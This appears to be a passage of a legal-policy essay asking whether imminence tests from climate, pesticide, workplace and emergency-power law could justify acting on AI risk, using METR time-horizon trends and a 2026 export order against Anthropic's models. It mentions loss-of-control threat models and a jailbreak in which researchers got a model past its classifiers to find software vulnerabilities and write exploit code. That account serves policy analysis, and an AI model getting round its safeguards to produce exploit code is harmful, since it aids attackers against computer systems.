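The Commission's commentary sets a somewhat looser standard. Under it, informed experts may differ over whether a peril exists, how imminent it is and whether other remedies would work. Some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea, so long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This is compatible with the judgment if the uncertainty concerns the date or the details. For example, engineers can establish that a wall will fail while disagreeing over whether it will take twenty-five years or forty, but not while disagreeing over whether it will fail at all.

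### Urgenda and the word "immediate"

Hungary wanted an excuse for breaking an obligation, whereas in the climate cases citizens complained that their governments had failed to meet one. Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. It won in 2015, and the government appealed twice. On 20 December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

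The Urgenda case rested on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life. Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives or welfare must take suitable measures against it. The floods and droughts at issue were decades away, but according to ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, the judges held that such a risk may take a long time to materialise, as long as it directly threatens the people involved, who can include society as a whole. On this reading, "immediate" refers more to whether a risk directly threatens people than to how soon the harm will come.

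The government also argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The judges answered that each country must do its part. Until 2011 the government had aimed for a 30% cut, and it never explained why its later target of 20% was safe. Delay would make later cuts more expensive and raise the risk of an abrupt change in the climate. The judges ordered a cut of 25%, the bottom of the 25–40% range that scientists and governments had endorsed, and let the state choose the measures. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* lists the order as implemented.

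The Supreme Court of the Netherlands demanded less certainty than the International Court of Justice because a finding of risk had different consequences in the two cases. It would have released Hungary from a treaty obligation to its neighbour in the Danube case, whereas in the Dutch case it required the government to protect its own residents but let it choose how.

### KlimaSeniorinnen

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than two thousand older Swiss women argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk and that Switzerland was doing too little. The court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or any equivalent national limit on emissions, and it had missed its 2020 target.

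The judges found it enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and did not require proof that Swiss policy had caused any particular illness. But they were more cautious than the Dutch court about the right to life. They said Article 2 applies only to a threat that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time between the threat and the harm. They decided the case under Article 8 and left open whether the women met the Article 2 standard.

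The judges also restricted who could bring such a case. Four women who had sued as individuals failed because they had not shown sufficiently intense exposure to climate change or a pressing need for individual protection. The association could sue on behalf of its members.

### Who may sue in America

American federal courts first decide whether the person suing has standing, the right to bring the case. That person must show that an injury has happened or is imminent, that it results from the defendant's conduct, and that a ruling could remedy it.

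In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case proceed by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the seas had risen by ten to twenty centimetres in the twentieth century and had already begun to submerge the state's coast. He wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". He also gave weight to the fact that Massachusetts was a state and had a statutory right to challenge the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought that relying on a century-long forecast built from a series of estimates made the imminence requirement "utterly toothless".

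Six years later the Court applied a stricter test, again by five votes to four. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They believed that it would pick up their conversations with clients and sources, and some had begun travelling to meet people in person. Justice Samuel Alito held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that an objectively reasonable likelihood was not enough. For the claimants to be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a court's approval, succeed in intercepting something and catch the claimants' own conversations. Alito held that they could not sue over such a chain of possibilities, or over money they had spent to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. In a footnote, he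 conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead.

The land that Massachusetts had already lost probably explains much of the difference. The state could treat future flooding as the continuation of an injury that had already begun. A citizen who sued an American agency for failing to prevent a loss of control over AI would be much closer to the *Clapper* claimants. The technical trend would have to continue, the feedback loop in AI research would have to sustain itself, a company would have to lose control of the resulting system, and the system would have to harm that citizen. A firm could sue over an AI agent's break-in to its computers, but it would still have to prove that worse harm was coming.

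### Why judges accepted the climate trend

Climate scientists could explain how emissions would cause harm. Carbon dioxide traps heat, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that warming is directly and linearly related to human emissions. It also accepted that today's emissions will not have their full effect for thirty to forty years, and that some of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Because emissions commit people to future harm, it was easier to justify acting before most of the harm was visible.

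Scientists could also say roughly where the danger began and how far away it was. Keeping greenhouse gases below 450 parts per million in 2100 would give a reasonable chance of limiting warming to two degrees, and newer research put the safe level at 430. The concentration was 401 when the Dutch appeal court ruled in 2018. An official can use those numbers to work out how much time is left, as the engineers could with the crack in the dam.

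Some of the damage had already occurred. The Earth had warmed by about 1.1 degrees, and Massachusetts had lost land. Judges could therefore compare the early stages of the forecast with what had happened, rather than take all of it on trust.

Finally, governments had accepted the science. They had helped to set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research, and had repeatedly endorsed its figures at international conferences. The Netherlands did not dispute the danger in court and had once adopted a stricter target itself. This acceptance was probably the most important of the four advantages, because it spared the judges from choosing between rival experts, which the International Court of Justice had declined to do.

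### The certainty test and the 2026 record

A government relying on the Danube passage would have to show that the 2026 record makes a catastrophe certain unless the government breaks an obligation. The growth of the time horizon shows that AI models can do much longer software tasks than before. Physics links a temperature record to later harm, but nobody has established how many hours of work a model must manage before it becomes dangerous.

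The doubling times show how fast the horizon has grown, but the trend is not inevitable. Carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet after a factory closes, but the horizon of the best model would stop growing if companies stopped training new models. People could still misuse the existing ones. Even if nobody intervened, a shortage of computing power might slow the trend.

Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is closer to the mechanism that people fear, but none of that work was fully autonomous. A government pleading necessity in court would find it hard to rely on METR's estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled, because it would have to prove its case without most of the evidence behind that estimate.

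In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. Their estimate bears most directly on whether the feared outcome will happen. A later measurement above the self-sustaining threshold would show that progress might become self-sustaining, but not that people would lose control of the result.

Warnings from senior people in the industry do the least to meet this test, because other informed people disagree. Even Jack Clark's forecast that AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 is well short of certain, and harm would still have to follow from that ability.

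A forecast with several steps quickly becomes uncertain. If a catastrophe requires four events, each with a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of the catastrophe is 0.9^4, or about 66%. For that chance to reach 95%, each step would have to be nearly 99% likely. A 66% chance of catastrophe would be a strong reason to pass a law, but it would not meet the Danube test.

### Whether human rights law already requires states to regulate AI

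The test for a duty to protect people is easier to meet, and some lawyers think AI already meets it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They concede that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI poses such a threat, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it highly probable. But they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

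Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where an activity could do serious and irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty. They combine it with the right to life, which already obliges governments to protect people from some threats. If both steps hold, a state must regulate AI before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

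The first step is open to dispute because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. Hungary made a similar argument in 1989, that the risks of the dams were unacceptable because nobody understood them well enough, and it lost. The defeat shows how little weight precaution carried with the Court at the time, but it does not settle the matter. Hungary was trying to escape a treaty, while a government that regulates its own AI companies usually breaks no promise to anyone.

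The Dutch ruling supports the second step on timing, because it allows a duty to arise long before the harm. It gives less support on proof, because both sides in that case agreed that the danger was real, whereas a government sued over AI would call its own experts. The government could also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, the field's closest equivalent to the climate panel's reports, which found that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control.

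Even if the duty exists, a court would have trouble saying what it requires. The Dutch judges had a range of 25–40% to work from, and no comparable figure exists for AI. A court could not derive one from precaution, because slowing AI down could also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines. The duty would also fall most heavily on the countries where the leading companies work. But the United States is not a party to the European Convention, and an order against the Netherlands would do little to slow a laboratory in California.

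The argument supports a duty to investigate more strongly than a limit on training. Under the European case law, a state's duty depends on whether it knows of the risk, and after METR's November report and the public warnings, no European government could easily claim not to know. It could still say that it had studied the danger and found the evidence too uncertain to justify a limit, and judges would probably accept that. A government that had never studied the question would be in a weaker position, like the Dutch State when it could not explain why a 20% cut was enough.

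## Pesticides, chemicals and workplaces, where imminence depends on how long regulators need

Judges in the climate cases had to decide how distant a harm may be before a government must act on it. For several American safety agencies, Congress answered that question in the 1970s with statutes that treat a danger as imminent if it is likely to hurt people before the agency could deal with it by its ordinary procedure. An official applying one of these laws still needs a rough idea of when the harm would come, and compares that with the time the ordinary procedure would take.

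### Definitions that compare the harm with the procedure

A company may sell a pesticide in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. To withdraw a registration, EPA has to start a cancellation proceeding, in which the manufacturer can demand a review by scientists and a public hearing. Under the rules described in the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the time limits for reports, objections and decisions could add up to 360 days, not counting the hearing. The manufacturer could then ask a court to delay the order.

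EPA can suspend the registration in the meantime to prevent an "imminent hazard". Under the U.S. Code, such a hazard exists when continued use "during the time required for cancellation proceeding" would be likely to have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, which includes people. EPA decides what is unreasonable by weighing the pesticide's risks against its benefits.

Congress took a similar approach to industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA normally controls a dangerous chemical by writing a rule under section 6 of the Act, but section 7 lets it go straight to a federal court and ask for remedies such as seizure of the chemical. Under the Act, a risk is imminent if the chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before a final rule "can protect against such risk". Unlike in a pesticide case, this finding does not take costs into account.

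Under Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a court can restrain workplace conditions that can reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone at once, or "before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by the Act's other enforcement procedures, according to OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*. Suppose an inspector finds workers digging in a deep trench with no supports. She could cite the employer and give him time to fix the problem, but the walls may fall that afternoon. A judge can order everyone out except the people needed to make the trench safe. OSHA's *Imminent Danger* explains that an injury is serious if the worker can no longer use the damaged part of the body, or can't use it well.

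All three laws require the harm to be likely and to come before the normal procedure could stop it. They differ in how long that procedure takes, so a danger eight months away could be imminent for EPA but not for a workplace inspector who can get the problem fixed in three weeks.

### DDT, aldrin and dieldrin

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, developed this reading in the early 1970s, before the pesticide law's current definition applied. The law then allowed suspension to prevent "an imminent hazard to the public", and officials had to decide what that meant.

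In October 1969 environmental groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture, who regulated pesticides at the time, to cancel all registrations of DDT and suspend them during the proceedings. He found that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals but that nobody knew what small doses did to people. In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), Chief Judge David Bazelon held that these findings raised a substantial question about safety, which was enough to require cancellation notices. For suspension, the Secretary also had to estimate the size and probability of any harm during the proceedings, then decide whether that harm made DDT an imminent hazard. Bazelon left the Secretary's estimate of the probability in place, but told him to reconsider suspension and explain the standard he was using.

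The Secretary had already concluded that a hazard could be imminent even if nobody would see its effects "for many years", and the court found this consistent with the statute. A farm worker who absorbs a carcinogen this summer may develop cancer decades later, after any hearing has ended. If only a diagnosis counted as harm, EPA could never suspend a pesticide for causing cancer. The sensible reading is that only the exposure has to happen during the proceeding, because the exposure creates the risk.

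In March 1971 EPA, which had taken over from the Secretary of Agriculture, issued cancellation notices for aldrin and dieldrin, two closely related pesticides, but refused to suspend them. It accepted that officials could find an imminent hazard at any point in a chain of events that might end in harm. But farmers mostly put these chemicals into the soil, where they were unlikely to spread far, and use of them was declining. EPA also thought the evidence of danger was mainly theoretical.

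In its 1972 decision, the D.C. Circuit found enough scientific support for EPA's view of the harm, even though other scientists disagreed. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that a suspension decision is a preliminary assessment of probabilities, much like a judge's decision to halt something until a trial is over. The court still returned the case to EPA because the agency had said it would weigh benefits against harms but had not discussed the benefits. Leventhal also warned EPA against limiting imminent hazards to crises. It was enough, he wrote, if there was a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the administrative process would realistically take.

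That sentence did not decide the case, and EPA could have refused suspension again, but it changed its mind. On 20 September 1974 its chief administrative law judge, Herbert Perlman, agreed that the two pesticides were an imminent hazard, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974) reported. The D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension the following April in a ruling also called *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A.* The judges repeated Leventhal's sentence and emphasized "substantial likelihood". They added that EPA did not have to prove the product unsafe, because the manufacturer had the burden of showing that it was safe.

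### The emergency order against DCPA

EPA can also suspend a pesticide before holding a suspension hearing if an emergency leaves no time for one. In 1979 it did this to several uses of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and Silvex, and a federal court in Michigan upheld the order, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. Blum* (1979). The court applied the same comparison to the shorter suspension hearing, requiring EPA to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the three or four months the hearing would take.

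On 6 August 2024, EPA used the power again to suspend DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers spray on crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. EPA (2024) described it as the first emergency action of this kind in almost forty years. The order, published in the Federal Register (2024), relied mainly on a study of pregnant rats. Fetal rats had disturbed thyroid hormones when their mothers received one milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no adverse thyroid effects at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that people who mixed or sprayed the product could absorb up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than twice the dose that had affected the fetal rats.

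Because rats and people may react differently, and some people are more sensitive than others, EPA wanted exposures to be at least a hundred times lower than 0.1 milligrams, the dose at which the fetal rats showed no effect. It examined 39 situations in which workers handled DCPA, and in 37 of them exposure was too high even with the best available protection. The label let workers back into a sprayed field after twelve hours, but EPA found that for most tasks the risk was still too high after thirty days.

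EPA feared that children exposed before birth could have a low birth weight, a lower IQ and poorer motor skills. These problems might not be obvious at birth, and EPA thought people who noticed them later would be unlikely to connect them with a pesticide. The agency reasoned from the rats' hormones and from estimates of what pregnant women were absorbing at the time, without waiting for evidence of a child with such an injury.

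In the Federal Register notice, EPA assumed that a cancellation hearing would take at least eighteen months and a suspension hearing about four. Farmers used DCPA year-round on some crops, so pregnant women could be exposed during either period. The only manufacturer, AMVAC, had voluntarily stopped selling the product, but farmers still had supplies and AMVAC could resume sales at any time. EPA also considered the benefits of DCPA. Without it, growers of vegetables such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue, while the effect on shoppers would be very small.

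EPA's timetable is open to objection. The agency had asked for the rat study in 2013, received it in August 2022 and completed its exposure assessment in May 2023. It then waited another fifteen months before saying that it could not wait four more for a hearing. However, EPA had spent much of that time negotiating restrictions with AMVAC, and it concluded that no practicable combination would be enough. Its past delay also did not reduce the risk to the women who would be in the fields during the next four months. The courts have told EPA to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, the benefits of continued use, and the nature and extent of the information it has. These factors do not include whether the agency could have acted sooner. In the Danube case, by contrast, Hungary's part in creating its own difficulty counted against it.

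Courts can still overturn an EPA suspension. In the 1980s, a federal appeals court struck one down because the agency's data were incomplete, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*.

### Waste that is dangerous now

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a U.S. law on hazardous waste, lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". This test does not compare the timing of the harm with the length of a regulatory procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted it in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996).

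In 1988 builders found petroleum in the soil at a fried chicken restaurant that KFC Western owned in Los Angeles, and the company spent $211,000 removing it on the county's orders. Three years later, when the contaminated soil was already gone, KFC sued the land's former owners, the Meghrigs, to get the money back. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately, and that there must be "a threat which is present now", although its impact may come later.

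Suppose a rusting tank is leaking solvent that will reach a town's wells in eight years. The leak is a present threat, so it could satisfy the waste law even though officials have plenty of time for an ordinary proceeding. The chemical law compares the time until harm with the time needed to make a rule. Under a similar test, the harm would probably not be imminent if an ordinary proceeding took one year.

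The waste law's approach would cover a dangerous AI model that thieves had already copied, even if they had not yet used it. It would be much harder to apply to a model that a company may train next year. A lawyer could argue that the research programme itself is the present threat, but a court would want to know what the programme has already released or done, which a trend line doesn't show.

### The rule as an inequality

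The pesticide, chemical and workplace laws treat a harm as imminent if it is expected to occur before the ordinary regulatory process could finish.

Nobody knows H exactly, so an official must estimate the probability that H is smaller than L, and that probability has to be high enough for a court to call the harm likely. The dam with a one-in-fifty chance of failing in Thursday's storm would fail the test because collapse is unlikely, even though a collapse would come well before any hearing could end. The dam that is certain to collapse in thirty years could meet the Danube test but would fail this one, because the town has time for an ordinary proceeding.

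One of the main reasons for requiring imminence is to leave decisions with the institutions that normally make them. The lead-time test fits this reason because it lets officials skip the ordinary process only when that process would finish too late. But the test gives a slow agency more emergency power than a fast one. If EPA lost half its lawyers and its hearings took three years instead of eighteen months, harms two years away would become imminent even though the pesticides hadn't changed. Leventhal's word "realistic" keeps an agency from inventing a long timetable, but an agency that really is slow still gains the extra power.

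### From sixteen hours to a working month

An official worried about AI could put METR's measurements into the inequality. She would need to choose a capability level, X, that she wants to act before models reach. If models are now at level x and their capability doubles every d days, they reach X after d × log₂(X/x) days. She would then check whether that number is smaller than L.

If she chooses a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and starts from the 16 hours METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon must double 3.4 times. The table below applies METR's doubling times for the trends since 2024, 2023 and 2019 and compares the results with a four-month hearing, a twelve-month rulemaking, an eighteen-month cancellation proceeding and the upper end of Leventhal's "year or two".

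| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Before 4 months? | Before 12 months? | Before 18 months? | Before 24 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 131 days | about 14.5 months | no | no | yes | yes |
| 196 days | about 22 months | no | no | no | yes |

If a rulemaking takes twelve months, AI would reach the one-month horizon before the rule is finished only under the trend since 2024. That result requires a doubling time shorter than about 108 days. METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, which would put the one-month horizon about four days after the rule was finished. No sensible court would decide whether a factory closes based on a four-day difference.

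The starting point is uncertain too. METR called sixteen hours a minimum, and if the true value was 32 hours, models would reach month-long tasks in about ten months even at 131 days per doubling. Errors in METR's human timings could instead lengthen the forecast. If they required cutting the sixteen-hour figure by 60%, the top of METR's range, the fastest estimate would rise from ten months to nearly fourteen.

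The result also depends on when the official does the calculation. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, so an official who counted from then but did the calculation in November would have used up six months. She would have about four months left at the fastest rate, eight and a half at the middle rate and sixteen at the slowest. Two of the three fits would now leave her less time than a twelve-month rulemaking takes. An agency would have to explain why it preferred one fit, and the company's lawyers would bring an expert who preferred another.

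### What an official would still have to prove

The calculation estimates when models would be able to do a working month of software work. That threshold is arbitrary, and a model that reaches it might be an expensive product for software companies rather than a danger to anyone. The statutes require evidence that people are likely to be hurt by that date.

In the DCPA case, EPA had an animal study linking a dose to an injury and an estimate of the doses workers received. An official concerned about AI has good evidence that something like the dose is rising quickly, but no study that identifies a harmful dose. A company challenging a suspension would also lead its brief with METR's agreement that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

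The 2026 record helps show that the harm would be serious, because a loss of human control would be far worse than anything a weedkiller could cause. It is much weaker evidence that the harm is probable, and an agency would have trouble relying on evidence that Anthropic has kept secret.

A pesticide manufacturer also has to show that its product meets the conditions for registration, for as long as the product is registered. That burden made it much easier for EPA to act on incomplete evidence in 1974. An official without a comparable licensing law for AI would have to prove the danger herself. She would also have trouble working out L. If no agency has ordinary power to regulate AI models, the ordinary process is an Act of Congress, and nobody can realistically project how long that takes. A legislature could settle this by writing a fixed period into the statute, or avoid the comparison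 by limiting the pace of development.

A mistaken suspension also does more harm when progress is fast. If EPA wrongly suspends DCPA for eighteen months, growers can buy it again afterwards. If a regulator stopped one AI company for eighteen months while its rivals' time horizons doubled every 131 days, the rivals would be about four doublings ahead when it resumed work. A narrower order would do less damage. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit pointed out that EPA could suspend only some uses of a pesticide or cap the amount farmers used. A regulator could similarly let a company keep selling a model but forbid it to publish the weights or run the model unsupervised.

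An official would have a much better case against a particular model. Suppose tests showed that a model reliably helped people with no training to make a dangerous virus, and the company planned to publish its weights next month. Like the farm worker's exposure, the release could not be undone, because nobody could call the copies back. A twelve-month rulemaking would finish too late, and the tests would be evidence of likely harm, so the official would not need a trend to prove either point.

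The trend would be more useful for showing that an ordinary rule may be out of date when it takes effect. If a rule for models with a sixteen-hour horizon took twelve months to write, the horizon would by then have grown to about 58 hours at METR's slowest rate and about 275 hours at its fastest.

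## American emergency and export powers, from power plants to the order against Anthropic's models

To suspend a weedkiller, the EPA has to show that serious harm is likely to occur before its hearings could end. The president and some cabinet secretaries have much broader powers and have to show less to use them. Many of these powers have no imminence test, and the officials who use them usually judge for themselves whether the conditions are met. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these powers to order Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest AI models, and the company took both offline worldwide.

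### Who decides that there is an emergency

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit presidential emergencies that had been running for decades. The president declares an emergency, names the statutes he means to use and publishes the declaration in the Federal Register. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act does not define an emergency, so it has no rule about how close or likely the danger must be. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

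Presidents have relied most on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets them block payments, property and trade in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The law restricts the kind of threat but not its timing. *The Captured Exception*, a Substack essay by harmoniousdiscourse that is hostile to governing by emergency, cites Congressional Research Service figures showing that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by autumn 2025, of which 46 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Tehran hostage crisis of 1979.

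In April 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. Importers sued, arguing that a deficit the United States had run for about fifty years could not be unusual or extraordinary. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the government's position that no court could review the declaration. The Court did not decide whether that position was correct or whether the deficit qualified as an emergency, which left open how much a president must show to declare one.

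Courts have therefore still not settled whether a long-running trend can be an emergency under IEEPA. After the tariff case, a company challenging an emergency order will probably do better to argue that the statute does not grant the power than that no emergency exists.

IEEPA also requires the threat to come largely from abroad, which would be a problem for a president who declared an emergency over the 2026 record. Most of the record concerns American companies, and its most alarming findings come from inside one of them. The president could point to a foreign laboratory, but IEEPA would then give him power over dealings with that laboratory, and it would not obviously let him order Anthropic to stop training a model in California.

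### Power plants and a shortage forecast for 2030

The Energy Department has already used a forecast to justify emergency orders. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run when he finds an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating capacity, or "other causes". Earlier secretaries mostly used it for hurricanes, heatwaves and similar events. On 23 May 2025 Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. He issued similar orders for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania a week later and for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado by the end of the year.

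Wright's first order relied on a seasonal assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. The assessment found that the Midwest could run short of reserves that summer if demand was unusually high. He renewed the Campbell order in August and November, when summer heat could no longer be the reason, and the department also argued that the shortage was long-term. Its July 2025 study of the grid in 2030 projected that power cuts could rise from single-digit hours a year to more than 800 if 104 gigawatts of generating capacity closed without timely replacement.

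Michigan's attorney general and several environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the Campbell orders. They mainly argue that a long-term trend is not an emergency. Michigan regulators had approved the closure years earlier, the regional grid operator had lined up enough capacity for the summer, and Consumers Energy, which owns Campbell, had bought a gas plant to replace it. A shortage forecast for 2030 leaves states and utilities several years to build plants or delay closures through their usual planning. Consumers Energy reported that keeping the plant open had a net cost of $80 million by the end of September 2025.

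A 1978 D.C. Circuit decision helps the objectors. The court upheld regulators who had declined to treat dependence on imported oil as this kind of emergency, and it described section 202(c) as a provision for temporary emergencies, such as those in wartime. The department can reply that, under its own regulations, years of poor planning may produce an emergency, although the utility is expected to make firm arrangements so that the order need not continue. It can also argue that a plant is hard to reopen once the staff have left and the owner has started dismantling the boilers, so the last chance to keep that capacity can come years before the shortage.

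That argument could justify the first order better than the fifth. If the department is waiting for new plants to open, it should be able to say when they will. Each order lasts no more than ninety days, so it will usually expire before a court can rule on it, and the judges then have to decide whether the case is moot.

An official worried about AI would want the department to win, because a ruling in its favour would show that a forecast can count as an emergency. But electricity planners know that the operator must cut people off when demand exceeds supply, and engineers can estimate how often that will happen with a given number of plants. The 2026 record has no equivalent estimate. Section 202(c) also covers only electricity, and no similar statute covers the training of AI models.

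### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

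The administration seemed to have ruled out compulsory controls. On 2 June Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to thirty days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing or permit requirement.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and Reuters reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

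Officials call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The bureau had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

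A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit task could produce the same code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku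 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, though anyone with access to the other models could check it. The government has not published its own evidence. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their support is some evidence that the jailbreak was minor, because a model that gave hackers real help would hurt defenders early, but the signatories were also losing a tool they used.

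### What the government had to prove

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to Reuters, an export control expert said that the department had never used the second power.

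Neither ground requires imminence. The government does not have to say when a foreign spy agency would get hold of the model, or show that this is more likely than not. It also does not have to weigh the risk against the product's benefits, the way EPA did with DCPA. Officials only have to conclude that the risk is unacceptable, and no judge has to agree before the letter takes effect.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, denied to a House committee in July that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the agency had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed such risks. Other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and he said they did not need to.

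He was probably right about the regulation, but the 2018 Act is less clear. It requires the president to run a regular interagency process, with a notice and comment period, to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Under section 4817(b), the Commerce Secretary may then control technology "identified pursuant to" that process. A challenger could ask when the process identified Fable 5. The government's best answer is that the same section lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that a licence is required. But the section describes interim controls as a way to control technologies that the process has already identified, and it does not clearly excuse the government from identifying them first.

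The military-intelligence rule also fits the order badly. It names particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco lost access because of a risk concerning China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent. Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend such a broad ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, a point on which the government and Anthropic disagreed.

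Courts can do little to check such a decision. Congress exempted export control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let people challenge arbitrary government action, as harmoniousdiscourse points out. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, made that argument on 23 June in a suit to overturn the order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

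### Whether using a model counts as an export

Legion's case depends partly on what counts as an export. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, he gets back an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server and he never sees them or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to his home country. The agency has traditionally understood "release" to mean sharing something that reveals the technology, such as source code. Between 2009 and 2014 it issued three advisory opinions, still on its website, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls.

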